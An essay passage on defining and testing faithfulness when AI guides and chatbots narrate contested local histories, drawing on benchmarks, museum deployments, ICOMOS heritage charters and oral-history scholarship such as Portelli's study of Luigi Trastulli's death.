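# Defining and testing faithfulness in AI systems that narrate contested and local histories

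## What it means for an AI system to tell a contested history faithfully

AI systems now retell the past as museum guides, archive assistants and general chatbots. A narration is any text or speech in which such a system tells what happened or what it meant. Much of the past is contested, in that groups with a stake in it dispute the facts, causes or meaning. People who build or buy these systems generally want the narration to be faithful, but "faithful" has three common meanings, and when accounts disagree, a narration can be faithful in one sense and not in another.

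In an invented example, a small logging town installs a talking guide in its visitor centre, and a visitor asks who founded the town. The town archive holds incorporation papers from 1924 that list the manager of a timber company as founder. In an interview recorded in 1986, a 74-year-old woman describes how her parents and four other families built cabins there two winters before the manager arrived. A fishing community that still lives at the river mouth has a tradition, passed down over many generations, that an ancestor led their people there after a flood and promised the river that they would stay. In their account, the company only renamed an existing village in 1924.

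Suppose the guide works only from the incorporation papers and names the manager. That answer has source faithfulness, which means it matches its source, whether or not the source is right. If someone then finds county tax rolls showing five households on the site in 1922, the answer fails on factual accuracy, which is agreement with the best evidence about the event. A guide with the same papers might instead name the five families because a web page in the underlying model's training text mentioned them. That answer would be accurate but not faithful to its source, since a visitor who asked for the supporting document would get papers that name the manager.

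Neither standard covers what the founding means to the people at the river mouth. The guide could cite an excavation report showing that people had fished there for six hundred years, and still treat those centuries as a prelude to the real story. The community could fairly object that the guide had missed the point of their history, even though every sentence was true. The guide could instead retell the story of the flood and the promise in a form the elders recognise as their own. That version would be faithful to what the founding means to them, even if the flood never happened and nothing in the story matched the incorporation papers.

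This quarrel is partly about what "founding" means and partly about facts, such as whether the cabins stood in 1922. Settling the river mouth, building the cabins and signing the papers are different acts, and all of them may have happened. Evidence can help date each one, but it cannot establish which of them counts as the founding.

Computer scientists tend to use "faithfulness" more loosely. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) defines it as the degree to which output stays accurate, reliable and "aligned with the ground truth or source material". This definition includes both matching the facts and matching a source, even when the two differ, as with the 1924 papers and the 1922 cabins. The review distinguishes them when it discusses measurement, since a tester can check a summary against the document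 alone but needs a known right answer to check a response to an open question. Heritage practice has a related term, "authenticity", for how credible and truthful the sources for a site's or tradition's values are.

### How a language model produces a narration

A language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next word or fragment of a word, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve the predictions. They then train it further to make its answers more useful. When a visitor asks a question, the model produces a likely next word or fragment, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete.

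The model doesn't look anything up in that procedure. What it retains about the town is spread across its parameters, usually with no record of which book or web page it came from. The procedure can produce a fluent sentence even where the training text had little on the subject. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on rarely documented subjects, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) observe that when models fail on such subjects, they often give invented answers.

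Retrieval adds a search step, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. *The Living Library* (Wang, Ronchi Darre and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind that the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library has opened to the public. The collection has roughly 300,000 records from more than forty repositories. A model transcribes each scanned page, then software cuts the text into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the software searches this index, and a language model composes an answer from the retrieved passages, which lets the user trace the answer to actual documents.

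For Wang and colleagues, a faithful response reflects the historical record, and a reader can attribute it to primary sources. Retrieval makes this easier but does not guarantee it, because the model can still mix retrieved text with what it learned in training, and the index contains its own errors. Handwriting remains the largest source of mistakes in the transcriptions. The library also publishes machine transcriptions before its curators have reviewed them. TRPL Labs' *The Living Library* (2026), the library's own plain-language account, defends that choice by arguing that waiting for sign-off would keep the collection unavailable for years. Each record carries its review status, and curators can correct or withdraw it at any time.

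In the invented town, retrieval would make the guide much better at citing the 1924 papers, but it wouldn't help with the tradition at the river mouth if nobody had written it down or the community had not agreed to share it.

A busy guide produces more answers than people can check, so testers often use a model judge, a language model that grades the output of another. In a common set-up, the judge receives a reference text and an answer, and decides whether the two agree, conflict or are unrelated. Malin and colleagues find that, among automatic methods, model judges commonly agree best with human graders. Their evidence comes from summarising, question answering and translation, where graders usually have a reference. When a founding is contested, the choice of reference determines the grade. A judge given only the 1924 papers would mark the manager right and the five families wrong, and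 could do so with perfect consistency.

### Where AI systems narrate history now

General chatbots are probably the most widely used of these narrators. Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that about half of US adults use chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* reports on a survey of 1,144 adults a month earlier, in which learning about the history of a subject ranked first among twelve possible uses of AI. 46% had used AI for this at least once, and 19% did so daily or weekly. "The history of a subject" must include many questions about topics such as bands and football clubs, so the share who ask about contested events is unknown.

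Museums have also been quick to adopt AI guides. At the Hubei Provincial Museum in Wuhan, visitors point a phone at an object and ByteDance's assistant Doubao explains it in a choice of twelve Chinese dialects. *China's Hubei Provincial Museum launches official AI guide fluent in 12 dialects* (Chen, 2026) also describes a district museum in the same city where digital versions of Cheng Yi, a Song dynasty philosopher, and Hua Mulan, a heroine of legend, give tours and history lessons. Visitors meet both through the same device, so the script would need some care to make clear that Cheng Yi is a historical figure and Hua Mulan a legendary one. In September, *Turning cultural artifacts into interactive learning companions* (Salway, 2026) introduced Google's Talking Museum, which offers conversations with more than 190 artifacts.

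London Museum's chatbot, Clio, answers from the museum's own data. According to Museums and Heritage's *London Museum reveals ‘Clio’, its AI collections chatbot*, the museum warns users that dates, titles and materials may be "simplified or rounded", and that offensive or outdated terms from older records may appear. A rounded date does no harm for most objects, but a guide that rounded 1922 and 1924 to "the 1920s" would leave out the invented town's dispute. A chatbot that repeats a slur from an old catalogue card matches its source exactly but fails the people the card describes.

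The Roosevelt library goes furthest: besides a text assistant for researchers, it runs a life-size digital Roosevelt that talks in the first person with hundreds of visitors a day. When a visitor asks about something that arose after Roosevelt's death, the system looks for a documented parallel from his lifetime and bases its answer on that. Wang and colleagues describe their experience of running the exhibit but report no controlled test of its accuracy. TRPL Labs identifies putting words in a real person's mouth as the risk to take seriously and lists it as unresolved.

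Archive assistants also serve people pursuing claims. In *An AI chatbot is joining the search for art looted by the Nazis*, Veltman (2026) reports on an assistant for researchers tracing stolen works, more than 100,000 of which have never been returned to their owners.

Museum visitors are wary of AI. The fullest evidence is the American Alliance of Museums' *AI in Museums and Community Trust*, published in March 2026. In its 2025 survey of 98,904 museum-goers, the Alliance asked an open question about whether museums are trustworthy. The question did not mention AI, but respondents brought it up often enough for analysts to sort their comments into themes. Many wrote that AI content would make them doubt a museum's accuracy. Others feared that AI would replace the knowledgeable staff who are the reason a good number of respondents trust museums at all. Some wanted clear labels on anything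 AI had produced.

The Alliance followed up in January 2026 with a poll of 2,045 US adults. 43% expected humans to develop all museum content, and another 29% accepted AI for emails and general website text but not for exhibition text. Another 19% would let staff use it to brainstorm ideas for exhibition text, and 9% had no objection to any use. Asked about disclosure, 45% wanted to know every time a museum uses AI to generate content, while 36% wanted to know when it is used for exhibitions but not for emails.

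The comments come only from people who chose to bring up AI. The poll question was about staff who write with AI, which is a milder case than a guide that composes answers on the spot without staff reading them first. People would probably be no more comfortable with such a guide.

### Why local history is harder than national history

A national history rests on many archives and generations of historians who have corrected one another, while a town may have only a run of one newspaper, some council minutes and a few boxes in a private house. Little of this reaches the web in a usable form. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025), a test of what models can answer about US counties, notes that search engines rarely index county newsletters, neighbourhood forums and municipal reports comprehensively. Models therefore have less local material to learn from in training and less to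 retrieve when answering.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) measures how models' recall falls as subjects become more obscure. Li asked 201 models factual questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The questions include the capital of Norway in the first tier, the year of the Battle of Hastings in the third, and when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in the fifth. Strong models answer nearly everything in the first two tiers. On the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 20.3%. On the seventh, the best models scored about 22–28%, which Li attributes partly to lucky guesses.

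Some of this decline results from the test's design, because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. The scoring also treats "I don't know" the same as a confident wrong answer, which makes a cautious model look more ignorant than it is and ignores a difference that matters a lot for a town guide.

*Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) sorts subjects by how often people view their Wikipedia pages, which avoids the circularity. It also tests retrieval-based systems on questions about subjects shown in pictures.

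| Monthly Wikipedia views of the subject | Accuracy of SKIP, the system under study | Accuracy of RA-CM3, a comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 74.3% | 71.1% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 54.2% | 52.7% |
| Fewer than 100 | 41.2% | 40.3% |

The two systems decline almost in step, which suggests that the cause is the documents rather than the design of either system. The researchers also reviewed 1,200 of the failures by hand. In 26% of them, the subject had no entry in the collection, and in another 12.1%, the entry existed but the search missed it. In 8.2%, the system retrieved the right material but still gave a wrong answer.

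Training on more varied material does not remove the problem either. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested Cultural Pangea, a model trained on culturally grounded data, on identifying which person, place or thing a text refers to. The model scored 81.1% overall, but its accuracy dropped by between 15.4% and 39.9% on the rarest 5% of subjects, depending on the measure of rarity. The subjects classed as rarest by each measure overlapped by only 37% on average, so using page views alone to measure rarity would miss many places with thin records.

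*LocalBench* comes closest to testing what a town guide does. It has 14,782 questions about 526 counties, drawn from census data, local news and local Reddit forums. The best model answered 56.8% of the narrative questions correctly. Web search improved Gemini's accuracy by 13.6% and reduced that of the GPT models by 11.4%. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the news and forum questions concern recent local affairs more than history, so the scores are a poor predictor of how a current system would perform in a local museum.

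Newer models may do better, but no model can retain or retrieve an account that nobody has recorded. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no measurable gain over time in factual recall among models of the same size. Larger models recalled more. Extra reasoning time helped most on the middle tiers and did not help on the last tier.

Errors about small places also last longer. A guide that credits the wrong family with a sawmill may go uncorrected for years, because the few people who would notice may never visit, whereas a wrong date for a world war would be caught quickly. Reference data can be wrong too. Li audited candidate questions taken from Wikidata, the public database linked to Wikipedia, and between 33% and 46% of the obscure questions covering varied kinds of fact failed a check against other web sources. Even a sound entry may settle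 more than it should, since recording a single founding year for a town means choosing what counts as its founding. Test sets for contested history are also concentrated in a few places. Half of the 500 events in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) come from China, Germany, and Russia and the Soviet Union.

The first task is to specify what a faithful narration of a particular history by a particular system must include and avoid, precisely enough that two people judging the same answer would mostly agree. The next is to test whether the system meets that standard. For the town on the river, somebody has to decide which accounts the guide should give, whom it should attribute them to, and what evidence would count against any of them. Somebody also has to decide who grades the answers and what happens when a person from the river mouth says the guide is wrong.

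## What heritage charters require of an account of the past

Heritage conservationists have long had to decide which accounts of a place to give and whose word to trust about it. The International Council on Monuments and Sites (ICOMOS), a worldwide association of heritage professionals that also advises UNESCO on candidates for the World Heritage List, has worked on this problem since 1965. Its charters are professional guidance rather than law, and the early ones are about repairing buildings. The charters are relevant to a talking guide because their drafters had to work out what makes a source about the past trustworthy and who may judge that.

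### The Venice Charter and original material

In May 1964, a congress of architects and restorers approved ICOMOS's *International Charter for the Conservation and Restoration of Monuments and Sites*, usually called the Venice Charter. Its preamble gives the present generation a duty to hand monuments on "in the full richness of their authenticity", but the charter does not define authenticity.

Article 9 requires restorers to respect original material and authentic documents, and to stop "at the point where conjecture begins". Under Article 12, replacement parts must fit the whole but remain distinguishable from the original, so that repairs do not falsify the evidence. Article 11 requires restorers to respect the valid contributions of every period instead of stripping a building back to one style, and Article 16 requires them to put a precise record of their work in a public archive.

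These rules apply quite well to narration. Suppose the guide in the invented logging town has good evidence that five cabins stood there in 1922 but none about why the families came. A restorer would stop at what the evidence supports. A language model may well add a motive in the same fluent tone, leaving readers unable to tell the guess from the documented fact. Article 12, applied to words, would require the narration to show which sentence is the guess.

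Houbart points out in *From Venice to Nara* that "authentic" in Article 9 of the charter describes the documents a restorer relies on, not the monument. Her evidence comes from the papers of Raymond Lemaire, the Belgian art historian who finalised the text. The charter therefore doesn't quite say that authenticity lies in original fabric, meaning the physical material of a building, though people often summarise it that way. But the people at the congress did think in terms of fabric. Four Europeans did most of the drafting, and Europeans made up almost 90% of the congress. Jan Zachwatowicz, a Polish professor, told the congress that a monument's greatest value lay in the authenticity of its form and material, and Lemaire quoted him in his general report. Thirty years later, Lemaire recalled that the congress had never explicitly discussed authenticity because everyone assumed its meaning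 posed no problem.

### Why timber buildings forced a change

That assumption did not suit wooden buildings. A stone building crumbles into a ruin that survives as an object, but as Shimizu explains in *Authenticity and Material Replacement*, a neglected timber building leaves no trace after about fifty years, so its keepers have to renew it at intervals. The keepers of Horyuji, a Buddhist temple in Japan, have replaced many sections of the joinery and eaves in its main hall. For Shimizu, the "original" in such a building also includes its form, construction methods and finish, so replacing a beam can be a way of passing the building on to later generations.

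ICOMOS heard these objections in the 1970s but never revised the Venice Charter. Hiroshi Daifuku, a UNESCO official who had signed the charter, wrote in 1976 that it was a little too European, even Mediterranean, and that many of its principles suited masonry. He doubted that Article 12 could work for unpainted timber, since a new piece may soon weather to look like the old ones. The next year Bunji Kobayashi, a member of the ICOMOS executive committee, asked for the conservation of building techniques and tools as well as buildings. Houbart found both letters in Lemaire's papers.

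The disagreement began to have consequences once places competed for the World Heritage List. The list's first guidelines, in 1977, set a test of authenticity in design, materials, workmanship and setting. Japanese conservators, who routinely dismantle, repair and reassemble wooden temples, feared that Western evaluators would misunderstand the practice. Stovel (2008), in *Origins and influence of the Nara document on authenticity*, gives this fear as the practical reason for the 1994 conference in Nara, Japan. Herb Stovel, a Canadian conservation specialist, helped to prepare the conference and co-wrote its final document. He also points out that in modern times only the Ise Shrine, a Shinto site, has been rebuilt as a replica every twenty years, though a popular account says this of Japanese temples in general.

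Michel Parent had already expressed the idea behind the change in 1979, when he told the World Heritage Committee that a Kyoto temple remained authentic even though its keepers had replaced its timbers as they decayed. In *The Nara document*, Jean-Louis Luxen (2019), who was Secretary General of ICOMOS at the time of the conference, finds it surprising that the organisers made so little use of Parent's report. In 1998 Luxen inspected the shrines and temples of Nikko, whose keepers have recorded every repair and the reasons for it since the 17th century. They replace decayed wood with identical parts of the same species, and note where each pigment comes from. Luxen thought Nikko in many respects more authentic than Notre-Dame in Paris, which the architect Viollet-le-Duc heavily remodelled in the 19th century.

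Nikko is a better precedent for an AI guide than an untouched ruin, because the guide's answers will change as staff add documents and suppliers replace the underlying model. Visitors can still have reason to trust those answers if somebody can look up what changed, when and why.

### What the Nara Document requires

Article 9 of ICOMOS's *The NARA document on authenticity* (1994) focuses on the quality of the evidence rather than the age of the material. It states that people's understanding of why a place matters depends partly on how far they can regard their information sources as credible or truthful. An appendix defines these as all the material, written, oral and figurative sources that make it possible to know the heritage's nature, specifications, meaning and history. Article 13 lists aspects of the sources that may count, including materials, use and function, traditions and techniques,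 setting, and "spirit and feeling".

By that definition, the logging town's incorporation papers, the 1986 interview and the tradition at the river mouth are all information sources. The guide's builders cannot dismiss the tradition just because it is oral, but they still have to judge how credible each source is on each point. The incorporation papers are good evidence of whom the company wanted to name as founder in 1924, but they are poor evidence that nobody lived there before.

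Under Article 6, where cultural values appear to clash, respect for diversity requires everyone to acknowledge the legitimacy of all parties' values. This requirement does not cover factual claims, so the guide could explain why the manager's descendants honour 1924 and why the fishing community honours the promise to the river, and still correct a visitor who thinks the valley was empty.

Under Article 8, responsibility for heritage belongs first to the community that generated it, and then to whoever cares for it. The fishing community therefore has a strong claim over how the guide tells the story of the promise. The article helps less with the founding of the town, because three groups can each claim to have generated that heritage. Under the article, each community should also balance its own requirements with those of others, provided that doing so does not undermine its fundamental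 values.

Article 11 has caused most of the later argument. It states that judgements about value, and about the credibility of sources, may differ between cultures and even within one. It concludes that such judgements cannot be based on "fixed criteria", and that assessors must consider each place within its own cultural context. Article 12 calls on people within each culture to recognise the specific nature of its heritage values and the credibility and truthfulness of the related sources.

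### San Antonio separates the account from the record

Delegates from the ICOMOS committees of the Americas met in San Antonio, Texas, in March 1996 to respond to the Nara Document. ICOMOS's *The Declaration of San Antonio* (1996) called it valuable for discussion but "incomplete". The delegates thought it excluded local communities from the first stage, identifying what counts as heritage. They disliked its concern for "minorities", because in the Americas a minority has often imposed its values on a larger group. They also wanted "cultural context" to cover the culture that created a place, the one it belongs to now and, as far as possible, the broader setting. In the logging town, those could be three different groups of people.

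The delegates' most useful sentence for narration, from a passage on archaeological sites, says that interpretation is "not inherently authentic, only honest and objective". The remains hold the evidence, but people interpret them differently as their interests change, so an interpretation can authentically reflect only the interests and values of its time. In their recommendations, the delegates concluded that nobody can control interpretation, but archaeologists can control the record, which must be truthful and reliable.

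An AI narration is an interpretation in this sense, so being surrounded by authentic objects does not make it authentic. The digital Theodore Roosevelt at his presidential library speaks in the first person, but his words are a 2026 interpretation of the documents, however good those documents are. The narration can still be honest if visitors can tell that it is an interpretation, what evidence it uses and which parts are inferred.

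Objectivity is harder to guarantee. The same declaration says that archaeological remains matter so much because the pre-European cultures of the Americas lacked writing, but the Maya had a full script. Experts who were trying to be objective made this mistake about their own continent's heritage, which is a good argument for keeping the record open to people who can correct it.

The delegates also proposed indicators of authenticity, such as whether local people identify with a site and whose identity it reflects. Stovel complained that they had reported these without fitting them into Nara's framework. He called their attempt to rewrite Nara's articles "seemingly futile", since it had no effect on later World Heritage guidelines. Separating the account from the record does not depend on those amendments, and it suits a system that can produce a new account for every visitor from one archive.

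### The 2008 charter on interpretation

ICOMOS next set rules for the account itself in the *ICOMOS Charter for the Interpretation and Presentation of Cultural Heritage Sites*, which its General Assembly ratified in Quebec in October 2008 (Silberman, 2008). "Interpretation" covers everything people do to raise public awareness and understanding of a site, including research and evaluation. "Presentation" is the planned communication of content through panels, tours, multimedia and similar means. The charter defines site interpreters as staff or volunteers. A talking guide would therefore count as a means of presentation, and the people who run the site would remain responsible for its content.

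Under Principle 2, an interpretation should draw on evidence from both accepted scholarly methods and living cultural traditions. It should show the range of oral and written information, physical remains, traditions and meanings attributed to a site, and its makers should archive the sources and make them public (clause 2.1). It should also be based on well-researched study across disciplines and consider alternative historical hypotheses, local traditions and stories (clause 2.2). Where storytelling or the memories of participants in the events are an important source, the programme should include them, either through recordings and displays or through community members who speak on site (clause 2.3).

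Under Clause 2.4, makers of visual reconstructions should work from detailed analysis, document their sources and provide, for comparison, any other reconstructions the same evidence supports. The clause applies only to images, but a spoken scene in which the company manager steps off a boat and surveys an empty shore is also a reconstruction, and it seems reasonable to hold it to the same standard.

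Principle 3 concerns context. Interpreters should distinguish and date the successive phases of a site (clause 3.2). This helps with the quarrel over the founding, because a guide that dates the river-mouth settlement, the cabins and the incorporation separately doesn't have to pick one founder. Interpreters should also take into account all groups that contributed to the site's significance (clause 3.3), and planners should consider the range of perspectives found in scholarship, ancient records and living traditions (clause 3.6).

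The remaining clauses cover how people should plan and review interpretation. Planners should combine the expertise of scholars, community members, officials, site managers and others (6.1), and respect the traditional rights and interests of owners and associated communities (6.2). They should open plans for expansion or revision to public comment (6.3), and agree in advance who owns texts and images and who may use them (6.4). Interpretation is not finished when the installation opens, and should be reviewed regularly (7.1). Evaluation should be continuous and include visitors and community members as well as professionals (7.3).

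Almost all of these clauses use "should", and ICOMOS did not write them as a test. The table restates them as demands that somebody could check in the logging town's guide. The checker can test a "text" demand by comparing the guide's answers with the sources, but needs records of how people made and maintained the guide to test a "process" demand.

| Clause | Demand | What a checker would look for | Concerns |
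|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Show the range of sources | Answers about the founding draw on the papers, the 1986 interview and, with permission, the river-mouth tradition | Text |
| 2.1 | Open the sources to the public | Each factual claim leads to a record that a visitor can consult | Text and process |
| 2.2 | Research across disciplines | A dated file lists the studies and specialists behind the content | Process |
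| 2.2 | Give alternative hypotheses | Where evidence supports more than one account, answers give each with its evidence | Text |
| 2.3 | Include oral testimony | Answers attribute memories and traditions to the speaker or community | Text |
| 2.4, extended to words | Ground reconstructions in evidence | Answers mark inferred or imagined detail and mention rival reconstructions | Text |
| 3.2 | Distinguish and date periods | Settlement, cabins and incorporation each have a date, or a plain statement that the date is unknown | Text |
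| 3.3 | Include all contributing groups | Across a set of answers, every group on an agreed list appears, with what it did | Text |
| 3.6 | Consider a range of perspectives | Planning notes list the perspectives and give reasons for leaving any out | Process |
| 6.1 | Plan with communities and specialists | Minutes show who took part and what changed as a result | Process |
| 6.2 and 6.4 | Respect rights and agree on use | Written agreements predate the loading of any community's material | Process |
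| 6.3 | Open revisions to comment | A public notice, a log of comments and the replies to them | Process |
| 7.1 | Review the content | Dated reviews exist, and new evidence such as the tax rolls reaches the answers | Text and process |
| 7.3 | Evaluate with visitors and communities | Evaluators come from both groups, and a log gives reasons for each change | Process |

Some charter requirements make sense only when applied to many answers together. A visitor who asks when the sawmill opened wants a date, not a list of every group that has lived in the valley. The drafters had whole programmes in mind, so a fair check of clause 3.3 would cover a planned set of questions and follow-ups. Whoever runs it would also need the list of groups beforehand, because a reader can easily miss that one has been left out. Auditors of a Tokyo information centre that covers the Hashima coal mine faced the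 same difficulty.

Clause 2.2 calls for alternative hypotheses but sets no minimum for the evidence behind them, so someone who denies a well-documented massacre could cite it to ask for equal time. The only protection is Principle 2's general requirement that interpretation be based on accepted scholarly methods. But Principle 2 also includes living traditions as a basis, and it gives no rule for cases where the two conflict.

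The process demands also assume that someone is in charge of the site. A museum can meet with the fishing community, but the company behind a general chatbot is unlikely to do that in every town its users ask about. The drafters noted that their principles may apply equally to interpretation away from the site, but the ones that apply to a general chatbot are mostly those in the text rows.

### Whether Nara leaves room for a metric

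Two phrases in the Nara Document seem to forbid metrics, meaning stated rules that turn an answer into a grade or a number. Article 11 rejects "fixed criteria", and an appendix of suggestions warns against imposing "mechanistic formulae" or standardised procedures when determining the authenticity of particular places.

The appendix has less authority than the articles. Stovel proposed it, and Lemaire, who was responsible for the French text, did not want it. Houbart traces their quarrel through letters from early 1995. Lemaire wanted a solemn declaration, while Stovel wanted a document that people could use. The editor of the proceedings eventually printed the English and French versions without reconciling them, and included the appendix against Lemaire's advice.

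Even at full strength, the two phrases apply only to judgements of value and authenticity. Whether the guide correctly reported the name on the 1924 papers is a matter of source faithfulness, and a checker anywhere should reach the same answer. The appendix also encourages cultures to develop analytical tools suited to their own needs, to document what authenticity consists of at each site, and to update their assessments. A town that agreed on written criteria for its own guide and revised them every few years would be following that advice.

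In 2008, Stovel wanted more structured models for assessment, with tangible indicators, like the one produced by a World Heritage meeting on historic canals. That meeting took place in September 1994, shortly before the Nara conference, and drew up a grid of possible indicators. The grid set six aspects of a canal, including materials, know-how and uses, against the stages of planning, building and use. The participants warned against applying it mechanically.

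His example of the Rideau Canal in Canada shows why the criteria must be explicit. Workers have replaced the decayed wood of its locks many times while keeping the original design. The canal would therefore fail an assessment based on original timber but pass one based on original design. In a commentary on draft World Heritage guidelines, Stovel called it meaningless to describe a property as "undeniably authentic". The word is useful only when the speaker identifies particular features and the values they express.

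Similarly, a visitor cannot interpret a guide's faithfulness score of 87% without knowing what the guide was faithful to and who chose the criteria. Nara rules out a universal authenticity score that would rank a museum guide in Wuhan against one in a logging town, but it does not rule out separate results for each demand in the table, judged against criteria that local people have agreed. The charters do not settle whether to combine those results or how to weight them.

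### The charge of relativism

If the criteria are local, a local authority might choose ones that suit it. Luxen thinks Article 11 "dangerously opens the door" to questioning universally accepted principles. The World Heritage guidelines copy the article almost word for word but omit the sentence on fixed criteria, and he welcomes the omission. He describes Gulf states that appeal to their own concept of authenticity when they want to rebuild demolished buildings, and countries that invoke cultural diversity abroad while denying it to minorities at home.

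Stovel concedes much of this. Many commentators had made the same complaint, that Nara let unscrupulous practitioners do as they liked. One of his examples is the palace of the grand dukes in Vilnius, which Lithuania rebuilt as a national symbol after independence. The builders had very few pictures to work from and destroyed part of a 200-year-old Russian barracks to make room. A narrator can do something similar by describing the palace in confident detail without mentioning the barracks.

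The danger is greater for contested history than for buildings, because Article 11 covers the credibility of sources as well as values. A ministry that dislikes survivors' testimony could say that its culture does not regard such witnesses as credible. The survivors could not answer this with Article 11 alone. They would need Article 6, which protects the legitimacy of their values as well as the ministry's, and Article 9, which requires credibility to be examined rather than declared.

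Stovel drafted an article that he thought would have prevented the problem. It would have required anyone proposing a project to respect the values that had gained local consensus, the information sources behind those values, and locally recognised ways of changing heritage. This might stop a minister from inventing a tradition, but it offers little where there is no local consensus, which is usually why a history is contested.

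Luxen's own remedy works better there. He would let communities keep particular approaches if they state their values clearly enough for outsiders to understand and then respect those values rigorously in what they do next. A tester can use both conditions by having the town write down its criteria before anyone grades the guide, then applying them equally to every account. If the town excludes the flood because no document records it, the guide cannot keep an undocumented anecdote about the company manager. This consistency makes self-serving criteria much easier to spot, though it doesn't show that the criteria are good.

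### Interpretation as a process

In *Process Not Product*, Neil Silberman, president of the ICOMOS committee on interpretation, reads the 2008 charter as defining interpretation as "an ongoing process of relating to the past", not as any particular narrative or script. On this reading, a tester who grades only the guide's answers misses most of what counts as interpretation, because a museum could produce excellent answers without consulting anyone.

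Silberman knows the charter as well as anybody, but he has a stake in how people read it. The charter supports him up to a point, since eight of the fourteen rows in the table concern process, either alone or together with the content of the answers. The other six concern only content. Clauses 2.1, 3.2 and 3.3 describe what the public should receive, so a guide that gave the wrong year for the cabins would be at fault however many good meetings were held.

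Silberman is most helpful on the problems the charter leaves unsolved. He asks what interpreters should do when geology and archaeology show that a creation story is poetic rather than factual, or when the memories of rival communities discredit each other's political claims. He worries that interpreters will implicitly discredit one version or merge them all into a new globalised myth. A language model asked to reconcile the town's accounts could easily merge them into a pleasant story in which the ancestor's people and the five families founded the place together. Nobody in the town tells that story, and it would fail the rows for clauses 2.2 and 2.3. Silberman offers no method for handling such conflicts, and he admits that the charter's principles remain "quite abstract".

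He also asks whether communities may refuse to explain their customs to visitors. Groups associated with Uluru in Australia, and with medieval Jewish cemeteries in Spain and Eastern Europe, have opposed turning these places into public heritage sites at all. If the fishing community keeps part of its tradition private, the guide's silence will look like an omission to anyone who tests the text alone. The tester also needs the written agreement to see that the guide left the material out as a courtesy to the community.

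### Who writes the criteria

The heritage scholar Laurajane Smith criticises the official bodies themselves. She uses the term "authorised heritage discourse" for a way of thinking and talking about heritage that favours expert and national voices. It treats old, grand and prestigious places as the obvious subjects, and tends to treat other people's memories as additions to a story that professionals have already framed.

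The way the charters were written gives her plenty of support. The official text of the Venice Charter lists a committee that includes a Tunisian and a Peruvian as well as the four Europeans who drafted it. Houbart found neither name on the version presented at the end of the congress, and concludes that someone added them later. Lemaire was one of the two men who wrote the Nara document on cultural diversity. At Nara, he was also among those who ranked monumental heritage above the intangible or modest heritage of native communities in Canada and Australia, a view the document was supposed to correct.

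The 2008 charter partly addresses the criticism by bringing communities into planning and evaluation, but it does not give them control. Clause 6.1 lists community members alongside scholars, officials, tourism operators and others. Under clause 6.2, planners should note and respect the community's rights. No clause lets a community stop a programme, and the institution would normally call the meeting, set the agenda and keep the minutes.

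AI may strengthen the institution's position further. *A Special Issue on Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (Stuhldreier et al., 2026) argues that when museums use AI to curate or generate displays, the institution's authority becomes both more central and more vulnerable. It also warns that AI-generated representations may lose their connection to cultural meaning without meaningful community participation. The piece introduces a collection of articles and reports no measurements, but the concern applies to the logging town, where a guide that retrieves its answers from the town archive will find the company's papers far more readily than anything from the river mouth.

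The tax rolls still show five households on the site in 1922, whether or not an expert is the one who finds or reads them. Smith's criticism applies to the choices made before any checking: which events count as phases of the town's history, which groups go on the list for clause 3.3, and whose permission the guide needs. If the archive's staff make those choices alone, a guide that never mentions the fishing community could pass every text row in the table.

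## Retelling oral testimony and oral tradition

The Nara Document counts spoken accounts as sources, but the charters offer no method for retelling one that conflicts with written records. The invented logging town has two such accounts. The 1986 interview is oral history, recorded testimony about events within the speaker's lifetime. The story of the flood is an oral tradition, passed down by word of mouth across generations. A guide's makers have to ask how well the woman in the interview remembered events and, for the flood story, they also have to ask how it may have changed as people retold it.

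### The death of Luigi Trastulli

The best-known study of a mistaken memory comes from Terni, a steel town in central Italy. On the morning of 17 March 1949, workers walked out of the steelworks to protest against Italy's entry into NATO. Riot police met them outside and within half an hour had shot dead Luigi Trastulli, a 21-year-old steelworker. The oral historian Alessandro Portelli interviewed Terni's workers from the 1970s onwards. His essay *Historia y memoria* (1989), the Spanish version of "The Death of Luigi Trastulli", compares their accounts with the newspapers and the court file.

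The written sources were unreliable. *Il Messaggero*, a pro-government newspaper, called the dead man Alvaro and reported shots from nearby buildings. The *Corriere della Sera* ran almost the same text, so Portelli concludes that both papers paraphrased a police statement. The Communist newspaper *L'Unità* called the single death a massacre. In court, union officials denied that they had organised a demonstration, but one of the organisers later told Portelli that they had. The prosecutor stated at the start of the first report that it relied on verbal testimony, so part of the written record is speech that an official took down.

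These sources at least agree on the date, but many of the workers put the death in 1952 or 1953, when the steelworks laid off more than two thousand people and the town fought the police from behind barricades. In an essay reprinted in *A morte de Luigi Trastulli e outros ensaios* (2026), a Portuguese collection of his work, Portelli says that half of the workers misdated the death.

Other details changed along with the date. Amerigo Matteucci, a building worker, described a general strike over the layoffs, in which women threw plates and pans from their windows at police jeeps. Even a careful book on the steelworks by Federico Butera, who had relied on information from workers, gave the new date. Dante Bartolini kept the protest against NATO but changed how Trastulli died. In his version, a jeep crushed Trastulli, and soldiers threw down their rifles when their officers ordered them to fire.

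When Portelli told people that they had the wrong date for the death, they carried on undisturbed. Antonina Colombi, whose husband lost his job in 1953, replied by wondering whether people get killed for demonstrating for peace.

Portelli treats the wrong date as evidence of what the death meant to the workers. Many of them had fought in the Resistance and took pride in answering violence, but in 1949 their leaders held them back and nobody avenged Trastulli. Thirty years later, one man was still furious that nothing had happened afterwards. The workers did fight back in 1953, so moving the death to that year gives it the response it lacked. The later date also gives the death a bigger cause. By the time of the interviews, the Communist Party had accepted NATO, and dying to oppose it, as Trastulli had, seemed senseless. Portelli considers this last motive marginal.

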